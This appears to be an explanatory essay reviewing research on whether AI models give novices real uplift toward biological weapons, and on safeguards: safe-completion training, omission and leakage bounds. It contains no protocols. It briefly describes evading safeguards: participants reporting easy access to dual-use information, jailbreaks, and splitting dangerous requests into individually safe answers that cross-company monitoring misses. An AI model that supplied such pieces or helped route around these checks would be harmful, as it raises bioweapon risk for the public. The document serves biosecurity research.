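*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that such intangible factors limited small bioweapons programmes, including those of South Africa and the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, as well as large ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse by restricting how knowledge spreads within a programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book of the same name, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that the work rarely met its sponsors' expectations, however much they spent. Specialised knowledge matters more because living organisms are unpredictable and sensitive to handling.

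Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agree that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts threat assessments, but think information technology has partly eroded it. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley concedes less about AI, arguing that new tools don't remove the barrier of tacit knowledge, since using them takes new expertise.

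If written instructions can't convey the skill needed to make a weapon, weapons are harder to make, but withholding the instructions also adds less protection. Leaving out detail most reduces the risk from people who could use it but couldn't work it out themselves, because complete beginners can't use it and experts don't need it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that much of this supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words. They cite a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemistry without formal training, and report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. The explosives case does not answer the point about living organisms, because chemicals behave more predictably. The dialogues with the models could not test whether a novice would succeed in following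 the guidance. Their stronger objection is that existing tests overlook how AI can help people who already have some skill, like the person in the lock example with 100 codes left.

"Tacit knowledge" also covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, who work at SecureBio, estimate how long a novice needs to learn them:

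| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure; recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience does little to prevent it. Part of their evidence is the many people who learn these skills, including thousands of students in an annual biology competition. But most students have teachers, equipment and classmates, and can ask for help openly. Someone working alone and in secret may learn much more slowly.

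### Novices in a laboratory

A trial that put novices in a real laboratory provides better evidence than either side's examples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

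On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 model users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). This is weak evidence about which group had the advantage, because two more successes among the model users would have put them ahead. The researchers had designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time.

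The other measures slightly favoured the models. In the task that involved growing cells, 69% of model users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Model users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 recorded steps. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have had no effect or even made success less likely, but a large benefit on these tasks is unlikely.

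The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the help they gave is the most that withholding answers could have removed. On the pooled estimate, blocking the models completely would have removed a gain of about 40%. Blocking them has some value when the harm could be very large, but it is not a strong barrier.

The trial covered only part of what a real project would need. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had separated and simplified some of the steps. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, especially as models improve.

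#### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found a cause for the low success rates other than missing tacit knowledge. The rates had appeared to support the tacit knowledge argument, and some readers took them that way. For one task, participants had to pick the right materials from a set and the right method for combining them, which takes a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 model users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work.

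But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Those 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. The hands-on part was still a real barrier, since 17 of the 29 failed, but bad advice accounted for more of the failure than the first analysis suggested.

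Better models can give less bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found and cope better with badly written questions. Finding out how much a 2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory would take another trial.

#### Larger gains on paper

Models help novices far more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than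 novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is self-reported, and some of the information may have been harmless enough for the models to provide. Still, it suggests that the safeguards in mid-2025 withheld little from the participants.

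Anthropic found a similar contrast between planning and laboratory work. Participants who had up to two days to plan a hypothetical weapons project scored much higher using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards than using the internet alone. But a 2024 laboratory pilot found no detectable benefit from using Claude. The pilot had only eight participants, who did surprisingly well on basic procedures even without a model. This fits the estimates by Jia and colleagues that people learn basic skills quickly but take longer to learn harder ones.

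Even a large gain on laboratory tasks may not raise risk by as much, because a novice also needs materials, persistence and a wish to cause harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that models made success five times as likely, they would associate that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is an informed guess, but a doubling would be serious.

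### Tools that fill in the gap

The reader's own skill matters less if software can supply what is missing. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. This weakens the claim that new tools always demand new experts, although the agents' ability to start using a tool does not show that they can use it well.

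Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish a general description but hold back parts of the method, design or data. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a test of whether agents can reconstruct a tool from such limited information. AISI built the test because restricting access to a tool achieves little if an agent can copy it.

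In AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), leaving material out of protein models' training data reduced the targeted abilities while sparing others, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. How well filtering works depends on how much data, computing and expertise someone needs to train the ability back in.

Restoring a missing detail therefore gets easier as tools improve. People with capable AI agents can now read a paper that safely left out its methods ten years ago, and nobody can withdraw its general result. Developers are in a better position than editors because they can change a model's future answers, though they can't recall answers already given.

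### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, teaches a model to lower risk by leaving detail out of its answers. Yuan and colleagues reward the model for answers that are both safe and helpful, whereas ordinary refusal training rewards it for deciding correctly whether to answer or refuse. The method builds on deliberative alignment, and first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical instructions, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives.

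During reinforcement learning, one score (s) rates how well the answer follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none. Another (h) rates its helpfulness, including any useful alternatives it offers. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

With invented scores, four answers to the same dual-use question might compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
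| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A general explanation scores much higher than a bare refusal, and full instructions score zero. But adding a borderline detail to the general explanation raises its score slightly, because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the loss in safety. The formula penalizes violations but doesn't strictly rule out mild ones, so the result depends heavily on how much they lower the safety score.

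The policy's threshold for illicit behaviour is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This is close to asking about uplift, except that the scoring model isn't told who the reader is. But if the user states a clear wish to cause harm, the policy calls for refusing even general information that it would otherwise allow.

Scoring a model's answers should make it less dependent on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's earlier o3 model fully answered one request and refused another that asked for exactly the same information. If that information is too dangerous to give, an answer that provides it should score low for either request. But the scoring model still has to understand the answer, which is difficult when the answer to a formal problem is only a number.

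#### How well it works

The researchers trained two versions of one model, one with safe completion and one with refusal training, and kept everything else the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

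They also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The two versions were equally safe. The method's clearest benefit in biology was that the safe answers of the safe-completion version were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

In a comparison of two models released by OpenAI, a grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers about biology, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Leaving out the most practical details should have this effect, because an answer that still reveals too much does less damage without them. However, GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its design, training data and general ability, so the safety training may not explain the whole difference.

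Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy gave some independent support for safe completion. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But most people can't judge whether a technical answer contains the detail a skilled reader needs, so these ratings are better evidence about helpfulness than about uplift.

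*ALTSTEER* (2026) also describes a method that goes beyond bare refusals. It keeps a model's existing boundary for refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. This is more cautious than OpenAI's approach because it doesn't ask the model to answer part of the request.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that answers obtained by bypassing a model's safeguards are often less useful, but its results come from older models and may not apply to those from 2026.

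### Answers that add up

OpenAI's tests scored each answer separately, but answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose someone has ten tries at the lock's 1,000 possible codes and gets two independent clues, each of which rules out nine tenths of the codes. Either clue alone raises the chance of opening the lock to 10%. A reviewer who checked the clues separately might approve both, because each leaves a 90% chance of failure, but together they leave only ten codes, which is few enough to try them all.

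Glukhov and colleagues make this objection in general form and propose limiting the total leakage instead. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one answer below ε, then the leakage from k answers is at most

k × ε + (a term for how the answers depend on each other)

When the answers are suitably independent, the extra term is zero. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the developer has to make ε smaller as the number of questions grows.

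Their simplest safeguard gives the real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

t = ε / (the most that any answer could be expected to leak)

and t is never more than 1. If the worst answer leaks 2 bits and the limit is 0.5, the model responds a quarter of the time. If a user may ask ten independent questions and the limit applies to all of them together, each answer may leak only 0.05 bits, so the model responds one time in forty. Harmless users lose the same share of the model's usefulness.

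Random silence is a deliberately crude safeguard, and a developer could do better by withholding only dangerous details. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any safeguard that meets their standard, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know overlaps little with the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers steer dangerous readers towards harmless conclusions. When a vaccine developer and a weapon maker need the same facts, no wording can inform the first without also informing the second.

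The theory is more useful for explaining why omission fails than for designing a product. To apply it, a developer would need a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what every potential reader already believes. The theory also compares what readers believe before and after they consult the model, whereas uplift compares what they learn from the model with what they could have learned elsewhere. An answer can therefore leak a great deal and still give no uplift if a textbook contains the same information.

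A company that reviews an account's history, as Anthropic does, can catch dangerous combinations of answers, but only within its own records. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same problem. Outside a study, each company would have seen only the questions sent to its own models.
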